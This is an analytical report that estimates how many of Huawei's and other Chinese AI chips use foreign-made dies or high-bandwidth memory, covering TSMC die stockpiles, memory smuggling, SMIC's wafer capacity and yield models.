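So 2.9 million dies is possible, but only if wafers were fairly cheap or yields were good. Good yields are plausible because TSMC's 7nm process dates from 2018 and was mature by the time Sophgo placed its orders, and Huawei can still use some flawed dies. A 70% yield on a die this big requires about a fifth of the defect density in Epoch AI's illustration for SMIC.

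Both counts fit a price of $10,000 a wafer, so the check cannot show which is right. It is more useful for ruling out extreme claims, because $500 million at that price could have bought at most four million dies of any quality.

SemiAnalysis's $500 million estimate may not be solid evidence either. It is exactly half of the $1 billion penalty that Reuters had reported a week earlier, and the maximum penalty is twice the value of the goods. SemiAnalysis may have had separate evidence about the wafers. But if it worked backwards from the penalty, the true value could be higher, since Reuters had written "$1 billion or more" and a fine can be below the maximum.

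### What Huawei's shipments required

The second check starts with the number of chips shipped. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and in September 2025 they expected it to ship 805,000 that year, including 653,000 910Cs. Each 910C has two dies and each 910B has one, so if the other 152,000 were 910Bs, the 2025 shipments would contain 2 × 653,000 + 152,000 = 1,458,000 dies.

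The mix in 2024 is less clear, because "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. The table shows both ends of that range, and its last column adds the dies lost in packaging at an 80% yield.

| Shipments | Units | Dies inside them | Dies used, with packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, if all were 910Bs | 507,000 | 507,000 | 634,000 |
| 2024, if half were 910Cs | 507,000 | 761,000 | 951,000 |
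| 2025 | 805,000 | 1,458,000 | 1,823,000 |

Huawei therefore used between 2.46 and 2.77 million dies over the two years. A stockpile of 2.9 million TSMC dies covers all of them and leaves 130,000 to 440,000. Huawei could have shipped every Ascend chip of 2024 and 2025 without using any SMIC dies, which would explain why no outsider has found one in those chips.

A stockpile of exactly two million TSMC dies would have put 1.6 million into finished chips after packaging losses, or 72% to 81% of the total. SMIC would have had to supply the rest.

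ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that Huawei has made about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs since early 2024. These chips contain 1.9 million dies, and making them would have used up about 2.4 million, close to the bottom of the range above. This rough cross-check suggests that nearly all of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, but Epoch AI may have relied partly on SemiAnalysis's shipment figures, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

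This evidence shows only that the stockpile of TSMC dies was large enough to cover the shipments. Patel and colleagues say their shipment totals include dies from both TSMC and SMIC. For every SMIC die used in those years, a TSMC die stayed in storage for later use.

### When the bank runs out

An estimate should subtract TSMC-made dies in the year Huawei packages them, regardless of when it bought them. If 2.9 million dies are subtracted from the total for 2024 and 2025, almost none are left to subtract in 2026.

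In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies to run out within nine months, or by about June 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used much of its foreign stockpile in 2025 and models the rest as gone by the end of 2026. Shipment figures suggest a slightly earlier date. Huawei used about 150,000 dies a month in 2025, and at that rate the 130,000 to 440,000 TSMC dies left at the end of the year would last one to three months. If Huawei used those dies first, they ran out by the end of March 2026.

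One forecaster of China's chip supply put the chance that the die bank had run out by January 2026 at 56%, and the chance of another incident like Sophgo's at 10%. The 56% calls for some caution because the forecast dates SemiAnalysis's September projection to 2024 instead of 2025. The nine months in that projection would then have ended in mid-2025, a year too early.

Huawei's reported plans for 2026 require more TSMC dies than it had left. Epoch AI estimates that leftover and smuggled HBM could support another 430,000 910Cs in 2026, and Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* repeats an unconfirmed Bloomberg report of a plan for 600,000. Each finished 910C uses 2.5 dies once packaging losses are included, so the remaining 440,000 dies are enough for fewer than 180,000 chips. Huawei needs SMIC dies for most of the rest, unless it had already been using SMIC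 dies and saving TSMC's. Either way, over the three years as a whole, any chips beyond what the TSMC stockpile can supply need dies from another source.

Huawei could replenish its stockpile of TSMC dies through a new intermediary. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another company, but they could not verify it. In August 2026 the House committee asked the Commerce Department whether it had found any diversion caused by foundries ignoring the due diligence rule, and no answer seems to be public. Finding another TSMC die in 2026 would not settle whether Huawei has a new supply, though a 910C with a SMIC die would at least show that Huawei had started to mix its sources.

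### Other foreign-made silicon in Chinese AI systems

AI systems also need networking chips and ordinary server processors. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses both, and the switches that link its 384 Ascends fill four of its sixteen racks. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis believe that TSMC makes the switch chips, which Huawei orders through shell companies and then stockpiles. They also believe that TSMC makes Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor on its 5nm process, which is more advanced than the one used for the Ascend. Kurnal's teardown of the Kunpeng 930 did not settle the question, and SemiAnalysis is the only source for the claim about the switch chips. If that claim is right, a system whose Ascends were all made by SMIC could still depend on Taiwan for the chips that connect them.

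The switch chips made at TSMC also affect how many Ascends SMIC can make. If TSMC stopped making them, SMIC would have to take over, using some of the limited capacity it needs for Ascends. Xiaomi and Oppo can also get their phone processors from TSMC, so Huawei could cut its own phone production and use the wafers for AI chips without leaving Chinese buyers short of phones.

Huawei's rivals are a bigger gap in the count. ChinaTalk estimates that nine other Chinese designers have shipped about 1.2 million AI chips, nearly as many as Huawei. The largest are Alibaba's T-Head with 470,000, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 200,000, Cambricon with 170,000 and Hygon with 160,000. Their chips are weaker, so the nine account for only 23% of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk classes as homegrown. Correcting the Huawei figures perfectly for TSMC dies would still leave the origin of that 23% mixed or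 unknown.

Some of China's AI chip output certainly used dies made abroad, often legally. MetaX designed a weaker chip, the C280, so that TSMC could make it under US export limits, according to a Reuters report carried by TrendForce. When the US Commerce Department halted some TSMC shipments in November 2024, Evertiq named Baidu and Alibaba as companies that might lose supply.

The export status of the S60, a chip designed by Tencent-backed Enflame, is disputed. TechInsights found that TSMC had made key parts of the chip and at first classified it as export-controlled, according to *AI chip made for Chinese company draws scrutiny* on NBC News Clone, a site that rewrites NBC News stories. TSMC said the classification was wrong, and TechInsights removed it while continuing its analysis. A senior Commerce Department official said Enflame had received no licence in 2023, 2024 or 2025. The dispute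 over whether TSMC broke the rules does not affect the subtraction, because TSMC did not deny making the chip. Chinese newspapers report that Enflame has deployed tens of thousands of S60s.

TSMC kept supplying these companies long after it had stopped serving Sophgo. The Straits Times reports that a person with direct knowledge told Reuters some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7nm process until 19 November 2026, although Reuters could not verify the terms. Samsung suspended some shipments to Chinese customers at the same time. A count of Chinese AI chips for 2026 therefore has to allow for more than ten months of new dies from TSMC, as well as any left in Huawei's stockpile. Designers who expected the rule may also have built up stocks of dies, and chips made with them could still be reaching Chinese data centres in 2027.

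## Subtracting foreign high-bandwidth memory

Counting only logic dies would classify an Ascend with two SMIC dies as Chinese, even if Huawei could not have finished it without South Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues gave an extreme case in September 2025. They expected Huawei to finish about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM, and more than 5 million if it had memory for every advanced logic die China could make. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, a forecast based on logic dies alone would have been about 17 times too high.

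Subtracting foreign memory matters more as the stockpile of foreign-made dies runs out. Most 910Cs made in 2026 probably contain SMIC dies, but their memory is still mostly Samsung's, so they count as domestic unless chips with foreign memory are also excluded.

### The stockpile

On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department announced controls on HBM sales to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them between those two dates. Other suppliers and routes bring the total to 13 million. Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to get its HBM into Western AI chips. Chinese buyers had time to prepare because officials and the press had discussed the coming rule for months.

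Most of the stockpile is HBM2E, a generation older than the HBM3 and HBM3E in newer AI chips. Patel and colleagues wrote that the controls covered only memory more advanced than HBM2E, but *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) says the controls cover HBM2E too. The later account better explains the rush, since Samsung would have had no deadline to beat if HBM2E had stayed legal.

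The 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or 1.3 million after packaging losses. But other Chinese companies got some of the stacks, and Huawei had used much of its share by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates how many Huawei had left. The stack counts below follow from Epoch AI's assumptions and include the memory lost in failed packages.

| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| China's stockpile | 13.0 million |
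| Huawei's assumed share, 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs, four stacks each | −1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs, eight stacks each | −6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 finished 910Cs. This is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to the assumption that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile. With 70%, Huawei would have had memory left for only 150,000 chips, and with 90%, enough for 410,000. Epoch AI also starts from SemiAnalysis's figure of 13 million stacks, so its calculation doesn't confirm the size of the original stockpile.

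Huawei can use the leftover stacks from its stockpile to make more 910Cs, but not to relieve a memory shortage for the 950DT. Those stacks hold 16 gigabytes (GB) each, while even the smaller version of the 950DT needs four faster stacks of 24 GB each.

### Estimating smuggled memory

US rules ban exports of standalone HBM to China, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes how one smuggler uses this gap, summarising The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. The smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak to be useful in data centres. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors, and the packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers then carry them into mainland China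 in luggage and car boots. Workshops there heat the packages until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp on the way.

SemiAnalysis had alleged a similar scheme in 2025, in which CoAsia Electronics and Faraday were supplying China with HBM attached to chips that did not work. Wang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3, for example through foreign offices or partner companies in third countries.

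Epoch AI bases its estimate of the quantity on CoAsia and Faraday, which it describes as Samsung distributors. Both publish their revenue every month. Epoch AI takes a normal level of revenue for each firm, treats anything above it as sales of smuggled HBM, and converts the money into memory at an assumed $15 per GB:

smuggled GB = (revenue − normal revenue) ÷ $15

It then assumes that 80% of this smuggled memory reached Huawei, which would be enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Using the smuggled memory in 2025 would let Huawei save stockpiled stacks for 2026, raising the number of 910Cs it could make that year from 280,000 to 430,000. If 80% of packages work, these figures imply excess revenue of about $450 million in 2025 and $180 million in 2026.

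Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and says to treat it as a scenario. Analysts are also speculating when they link the revenue to smuggling. A memory distributor's revenue might have jumped because memory prices rose sharply over the same period. Wang and colleagues report that the average price of CXMT's memory rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters from mid-2025. Together, these increases more than quadrupled the price, so a distributor whose prices rose that fast would have quadrupled its revenue by selling the same amount of legal memory.

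The assumed price is another weak point. At $15 per GB, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which fits what a Shenzhen broker recalled, that an HBM3E stack sold for several hundred dollars in late 2025. The same broker told The Information that the price had reached about $4,000 by November 2026. If the distributors had received $4,000 a stack, $180 million would have paid for only 45,000 stacks, and Huawei's share would have been enough for about 7,000 950DTs, not 80,000. That is an extreme case, because the price was lower earlier in the year and smugglers further down the chain probably take most of the markup.

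Other errors would make the estimate too low. It leaves out every seller except the two distributors, including couriers who carry memory in their luggage and don't publish monthly revenue. SemiAnalysis believed by September 2025 that the route through CoAsia and Faraday had closed and that both companies' revenue was back to normal, so later smuggling may have gone through firms that Epoch AI's method does not cover.

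Epoch AI's estimate may also count some memory twice. It treats all of SemiAnalysis's 13 million as stockpiled before the controls and then adds smuggled memory. But the 13 million includes "other providers and methods of shipment", which could cover memory that CoAsia and Faraday sold after the controls began.

The Information's report is little help in estimating how much memory is smuggled. It says the full extent is unclear, and Stan quotes TechRadar's complaint that the report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with the export rules.

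### Huawei's 2026 chips by type of memory

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips. The table divides them by memory source, and its last column gives each row in H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's performance figures.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
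| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese firm XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Subtracting foreign high-bandwidth memory removes 510,000 of these chips, or 34%. The share of computing power removed is larger, at 43%, because the 910C has a higher peak speed than either version of the 950. About three-quarters of the remaining 990,000 chips are 950PRs.

The 950PR line is therefore the most important one to check. It is less certain than it looks, because the 750,000 comes from a press report about Huawei's plans and the origin of the memory is inferred. Huawei announced in 2025 that the chip would have "self-developed high-bandwidth memory" (Li, *Huawei Ascend 950 to feature in-house HBM in 2026*). Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the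 memory modules too far from the compute dies for HBM. CXMT made plenty of LPDDR by early 2026 and could have supplied it, but no published teardown shows that it did.

The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C, 128 GB, but reads it half as fast, at 1.6 terabytes (TB) per second against 3.2. The 950DT reads at 4 TB per second. Slower reading matters less during prefill, the stage when a language model processes the user's prompt, because the chip handles many tokens (words or parts of words) at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. It matters more in the next stage, decode, when the model generates its answer one token at a time and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each one.

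If a model's weights take up 80 GB, a 950PR needs 50 milliseconds to read them once, so it can produce at most 20 tokens per second for each user. The limit is 40 on a 910C and 50 on a 950DT. A chip serving many users at once can use each reading for all of them, but this doesn't raise the limit for any one user.

Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT. That division is sensible, but the 950PR is a poor substitute for the chips lost by subtracting foreign HBM. It accounts for half the units in Epoch AI's data but only 31% of their combined memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues went further in 2025, calling slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them at large scale.

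### Forecasts of Chinese HBM

The estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory depends on how much HBM CXMT can make. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected about 2 million stacks in 2026. Grunewald, who co-wrote *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, expected about 7 million. Epoch AI gives its estimate in finished chips, which works out to roughly 1.4 million CXMT stacks, assuming four stacks per 950DT and 80% packaging yield.

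The next table converts all three into 950DTs, using Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output.

| Forecast | CXMT stacks in 2026 | 950DTs for Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (implied) | 1.4 million | 210,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2 million | 300,000 |
| Grunewald | 7 million | 1,050,000 |

XMC accounts for the other 30,000 in Epoch AI's total. According to Tom's Hardware, XMC bought enough equipment to process around 3,000 wafers a month for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach ten times that rate by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI likewise puts XMC's output at a tenth of CXMT's.

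Much of the gap between the forecasts could come from timing. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would use nearly 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Applying the higher rate to the whole year would greatly overestimate the amount of memory. Epoch AI treats 30,000 as the December rate and allows five months for a wafer to end up in a finished chip, so wafers started after July don't count towards 2026. Without these two adjustments, its estimate of 1.4 million stacks would be four times as large, about 5.6 million, which is fairly close to Grunewald's forecast.

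Yield is the other big uncertainty. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies work and that 70% of those survive stacking, for an overall yield of about 25%. An HBM3 die is three or four times as large as an ordinary memory die, so it is more likely to contain a defect. Dies can also crack or warp during stacking. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) reports that CXMT is adopting SK Hynix's method of heating the whole stack at once, which is faster and carries heat away better but makes warping harder to control. Some experts told Zakaria that CXMT's HBM3 yield would probably not pass 40% until the second half of 2026.

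CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly on HBM. A wafer of ordinary memory yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and in 2026 ordinary memory also earned better margins. CXMT's listing prospectus sets out how the company will spend 29.5 billion yuan and does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect CXMT to shift more wafers to HBM, mainly because the government wants it to.

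### Evidence from late 2026

The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported around the end of August that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Two months later, Reuters reported that CXMT planned to start production within another two months, even though only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, saw the decision as a sign of how short of memory China is. Given Epoch AI's five-month delay, wafers that CXMT starts in November or December won't be in finished chips until spring 2027. Almost all the Chinese HBM in 2026's chips therefore has to be HBM3. Wang and colleagues said in June that CXMT was still struggling to make HBM3 reliably.

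*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. "In volume" is vague, and a million stacks might not count because that is small by Samsung's standards, but 7 million would be hard to miss. The evidence fits SemiAnalysis's or Epoch AI's forecast much better, and even those may turn out too high.

Prices also point to a shortage. Reuters reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, up 20% to 50% from two months earlier. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy HBM on the grey market at several times the price abroad. Four stacks at the Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 each would cost $16,000, or 43% of the card's price.

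The price rises are weaker evidence about HBM in particular. The 950PR probably has no HBM, yet its price rose by about 30% between the start of the year and September, more than the 910C's. Ordinary memory had also become expensive, and demand for AI chips of all kinds was strong.

The most direct evidence is a report about Huawei's next flagship, the Ascend 960DT. Stan, again summarising The Information, writes that Huawei has told some customers the chip will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If this is right, Huawei does not expect CXMT to supply enough HBM for its main product of 2027. Foreign memory would also be harder to count, because an estimate based on Huawei's purchases would not include memory bought by cloud companies and their brokers.

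### Who makes Huawei's HBM?

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0. It describes both as its own HBM but has not said where or how they are made, according to Reuters.

Huawei seems to be doing serious design work on HBM. It plans to present a custom version at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026). The design has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, the newest standard. Bandwidth is the number of connections multiplied by the speed of each, so Huawei could match the roughly 2 TB per second of a basic HBM4 stack with connections that run half as fast. That would suit a memory maker whose chips are slower than its rivals'. Wang and colleagues expect custom HBM from Huawei and CXMT to close the gap in bandwidth.

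The design joins five layers by bonding whole wafers before cutting them into stacks. This allows very dense connections, but chipmakers can't discard bad dies before bonding, so one bad layer can ruin a stack. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, 59% of five-layer stacks have no bad dies. If 70% work, only 17% do. Chipmakers can repair some faults with spare circuits. The paper's title does not indicate who would make the memory or how much they would make.

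Tearing down a 950DT would be the best way to find out who makes HiZQ 2.0, since the big memory makers' dies are fairly easy to recognise. If all of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates turned out to use Korean memory, subtracting them would leave only the 750,000 950PRs, and none of Huawei's 2026 output would have Chinese HBM.

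## Estimating how many AI dies SMIC prints itself

Once the TSMC dies are gone, Huawei needs dies printed in China, and most of those come from SMIC. These dies still count as domestic when foreign-made dies are excluded, but SMIC prints them on imported machines, so their number is only an upper limit on what China could make with its own equipment.

SMIC does not publish its 7nm output or its yields. Forecasters therefore multiply five quantities:

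good AI dies = advanced wafer starts × Huawei's share × share for AI chips × die sites per wafer × yield

Grunewald's forecast for 2026 starts with 60,000 advanced wafers a month, or 720,000 a year. In the forecast, Huawei gets 75% of them (540,000) and uses half of those for AI chips (270,000, or 22,500 a month). The die measures 666 mm². Grunewald uses a yield of about 47%, the mean of three reported figures (35%, 40% and 65%). The result is about 9.4 million good dies, enough for 4.7 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

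That total implies about 75 die sites per wafer. The approximation in the die-bank calculation gives 80 because it does not account for the cutting lanes between dies or the unusable rim of the wafer.

Halving any input halves the result, so the inputs with the widest range of plausible values create the most uncertainty. The table shows the result with one input changed at a time.

| Input | Grunewald's value | Alternative | Good dies |
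|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month | 60,000 | 20,000 | 3.1 million |
| Huawei's share | 75% | 50% | 6.3 million |
| Share for AI chips | 50% | 25% | 4.7 million |
| Die sites per wafer | 75 | 80 | 10.1 million |
| Yield | 47% | 35% | 7.1 million |
| Yield | 47% | 65% | 13.1 million |

Wafer capacity affects the result most, since published figures range from under 20,000 to 60,000. The alternative values for the two shares are only illustrations, because nobody outside the companies seems to have measured either share.

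### How many wafers SMIC can process

Outsiders often infer a fab's capacity from its scanners. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, had heard that SMIC's first 7nm fab would have 15 advanced immersion scanners by mid-2024. They assumed each scanner could expose 165 wafer layers an hour and each wafer needed 60 such layers. Running around the clock for 30 days, the scanners would finish 15 × 165 × 720 ÷ 60, or about 30,000 wafers, which matches the capacity they gave. This leaves no time for maintenance, and if the scanners ran 80% of the time, they would finish about 24,000 wafers.

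In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's total capacity at 7nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative.

Nikkei's sources gave a much lower number a few months later, in February. According to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), they said China was making fewer than 20,000 relatively advanced wafers a month and aimed to reach 100,000 in one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* adds a target of half a million a month by 2030. The same article cites a UBS estimate that all Chinese fabs together can start 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at 28nm and below. SMIC's 7nm lines would be only part of that.

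Some of the gap may arise because Nikkei was describing output, while a line can count as capacity once its machines are in place. But SMIC's own expansion figures fit a lower starting point better. The company planned to add about 40,000 12-inch (300 mm) wafers of monthly capacity across all its processes in 2026, after adding 50,000 in 2025, according to Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand*. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that SMIC would double its 7nm capacity in 2026, according to TrendForce's summary. Doubling from 45,000 wafers a month would take more than the whole planned expansion, while doubling from 20,000 would take half of it.

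SMIC could also convert older lines to 7nm, which would not count as new capacity. Patel and colleagues alleged in 2023 that SMIC was already buying machines "for 28nm" and using them for 7nm.

SMIC's revenue is another rough check. Its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.097 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, according to AnySilicon, or about 488,000 12-inch wafers. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity that quarter. If SMIC made 50,000 7nm wafers a month and sold them at an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would account for $1.5 billion, half of the quarter's revenue. The rest of its output would then have sold for about $1,200 per 12-inch wafer, which looks cheap. With 20,000 7nm wafers a month, the rest would have sold for about $1,800. This check is weak because SMIC may charge Huawei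 much less than $10,000 per wafer.

SMIC's newer results don't show how many AI dies it makes. Its revenue rose to $3.19 billion in the third quarter, and co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited AI-related demand. But the products Ma (2026) lists in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* are specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, which manage power, and none is an AI processor. No figure for SMIC's 7nm capacity from the second half of 2026 seems to be public.

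### Huawei's own fabs and Hua Hong

SMIC may not remain the only Chinese maker of Ascend dies. The Financial Times reported that one fab dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would begin production by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026. At full capacity, the three fabs together could make more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time of the report.

Huawei's spending is consistent with a project of that size. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some of those machines may never make chips for sale, because Huawei also takes tools apart to copy them at SiCarrier, its toolmaking affiliate.

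A fab can buy chipmaking tools long before it can make large dies with them. Tom's Hardware doubts, in *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, that Huawei's own fab was good enough for data-centre chips in 2025. Two Huawei-linked companies, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, were still building pilot lines in early 2026. The plans for these fabs are therefore poor evidence of how many dies they made in 2026.

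Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is closer to adding some output. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on government orders. The licenses could save Hua Hong years of development, but wafers it starts in December will not become finished chips until well into 2027.

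SMIC's co-chief executive Liang Mong-Song has also been helping the company's Beijing plants copy the process used at its Shanghai plants, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*.

Dies from all of these plants would count as domestic under the die-removal test. A forecast limited to SMIC would miss some of them, and a forecast based on the national target of 100,000 wafers could count dies from Huawei's fabs twice if it added those fabs separately.

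### How many of the wafers become Ascends

Forecasts of Ascend dies differ even more than forecasts of capacity. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese fabs in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. JP Morgan counts in units of 700 mm², which is probably close to the size of a SMIC-made 910B. Patel and colleagues had expected SMIC to print about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for almost 1.5 million Ascends.

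At Grunewald's yield, a wafer gives 35 good dies. The next table uses that to convert each forecast into wafers.

| Forecast | Year | Ascend dies | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan | 2025 | 600,000–650,000 | 1,500 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 2.5 million | 6,000 |
| JP Morgan | 2026 | 800,000–850,000 | 2,000 |
| Grunewald | 2026 | 9.4 million | 22,500 |

Pessimism about yield cannot explain JP Morgan's low numbers. Even if only one die in ten worked, its 2026 forecast would take about 9,000 wafers a month. JP Morgan must therefore expect SMIC to have much less capacity than 60,000 wafers, or to give much less of it to Ascends. (An American official's estimate for 2025, 200,000 chips, would take fewer wafers still.)

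Patel and colleagues wrote that Ascends got a fairly small share of SMIC's capacity in 2025 because phone chips were better business. They thought this could change quickly, and that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month "to produce millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million of the 910C's dies, so the monthly output cannot be right. Tom's Hardware gives the output as several million a year, which is possible with that many wafers a month.

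Tom's Hardware also attributes to SemiAnalysis the claim that Huawei would get over 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026 if SMIC gave half of its output to Ascend chips, even with yields below 50%. These numbers aren't consistent either. Half of 60,000 wafers a month is 90,000 wafers a quarter, enough for 7.2 million dies, so getting 5 million good ones would require a yield of about 70%.

Grunewald's split between AI chips and everything else leaves 270,000 wafers a year for Huawei's other products, which can be compared with Huawei's phone sales. If all those wafers were used for 137 mm² phone processors, each would have room for about 460 processors, and a 70% yield would give Huawei 87 million a year. Epoch AI says only that Huawei ships tens of millions of phones. Server and networking chips use some of the wafers too, but 87 million is high enough to suggest that Grunewald's wafer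 total is too large.

Huawei's 75% share may also shrink. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. JP Morgan expected Cambricon, one of Huawei's main rivals, to go from 25,000–30,000 large dies in 2025 to 300,000–350,000 in 2026. Based on JP Morgan's forecasts, Huawei's share of the two companies' combined dies would fall from 96% to 72%, without counting other designers.

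### Yield and die size

A die twice as large must have no defects in either half. If 70% of small dies are defect-free, only 49% (70% of 70%) of dies twice that size will be. That is why yield falls exponentially with area in the simple model, e^(−D × A), where D is defect density and A is die area.

Grunewald's calculation uses reported yields directly, so it does not need a defect density, but a density makes it possible to compare reports about different chips. The usual figure for SMIC, attributed to SemiAnalysis, is 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At that density, the yield would be e^(−0.14 × 6.65), or 39%, for the 910C's 6.65 cm² die and 57% for the 950's 4 cm² die.

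Epoch AI's example, in which a 70% yield at 137 mm² implies 12% at 800 mm², corresponds to a defect density of 0.26.

| Die | Area | Yield at 0.14 per cm² | Yield at 0.26 per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 83% | 70% |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 57% | 35% |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 39% | 18% |
| Epoch AI's large die | 800 mm² | 33% | 12% |

The two densities give fairly similar yields for the phone chip, but for the 910C, one gives more than twice as many good dies as the other. Neither number was measured on an AI chip. Epoch AI assumed its 70% as an illustration. The 0.14 comes from a September 2023 report by Patel and colleagues on the Kirin 9000S, an earlier phone processor of about 107 mm², which passed on "a few soft remarks" from sources in China. They introduced the number with "Allegedly" and said that hearsay was not enough by itself. As further evidence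 of good yield, they pointed to clean-looking cross-sections and to phones that performed much alike. This was reasonable evidence of good yield on the phone chip, but it gives little basis for choosing between 39% and 18% for a die six times as large.

Press reports match the defect density of 0.14 but not its date. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that Huawei's yield on its latest AI chips was close to 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. For a 910C die, a 40% yield corresponds to a density of 0.14 and a 20% yield to 0.24. If SMIC had already reached 0.14 in September 2023, the yield in early 2024 should have been about 39%, not 20%. The 2023 rumour may have been too optimistic, or many dies may have been free of defects but too slow or too power-hungry to sell, a loss that the formula leaves out.

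The reports also don't make clear what counts as a good die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* discusses a Korean report that four out of five 910Bs were defective. Machine translations of that report differed on whether the chips were unusable or only had defects, which Huawei could often work around.

The yield can be much higher if it counts all usable dies rather than only perfect ones. At 0.14 defects per cm², 39% of 910C dies have no defect and another 37% have exactly one. If Huawei can rescue seven in ten of the dies with one defect, it can use 65% of all dies. So the 40% and 65% in Grunewald's average could describe the same wafers, with the first counting perfect dies and the second usable ones. In that case 65% is the right input, and averaging it with the others makes the result too low. But if 65% is the share of perfect dies, SMIC would need a defect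 density of 0.065 per cm², which is hard to believe because it is slightly better than the level Patel and colleagues gave for TSMC in 2023.

Using smaller dies gives Huawei more chips from the same wafers. The approximation gives about 143 die sites per wafer for the 950 and 80 for the 910C. At 0.14 defects per cm², a wafer yields 82 good 950 dies, enough for 41 chips, or 32 good 910C dies, enough for 16. A 950 has about half the computing rate of an H100, while a 910C has about 0.8 times the H100's rate, but a wafer of 950s still provides about 60% more computing power than a wafer of 910Cs.

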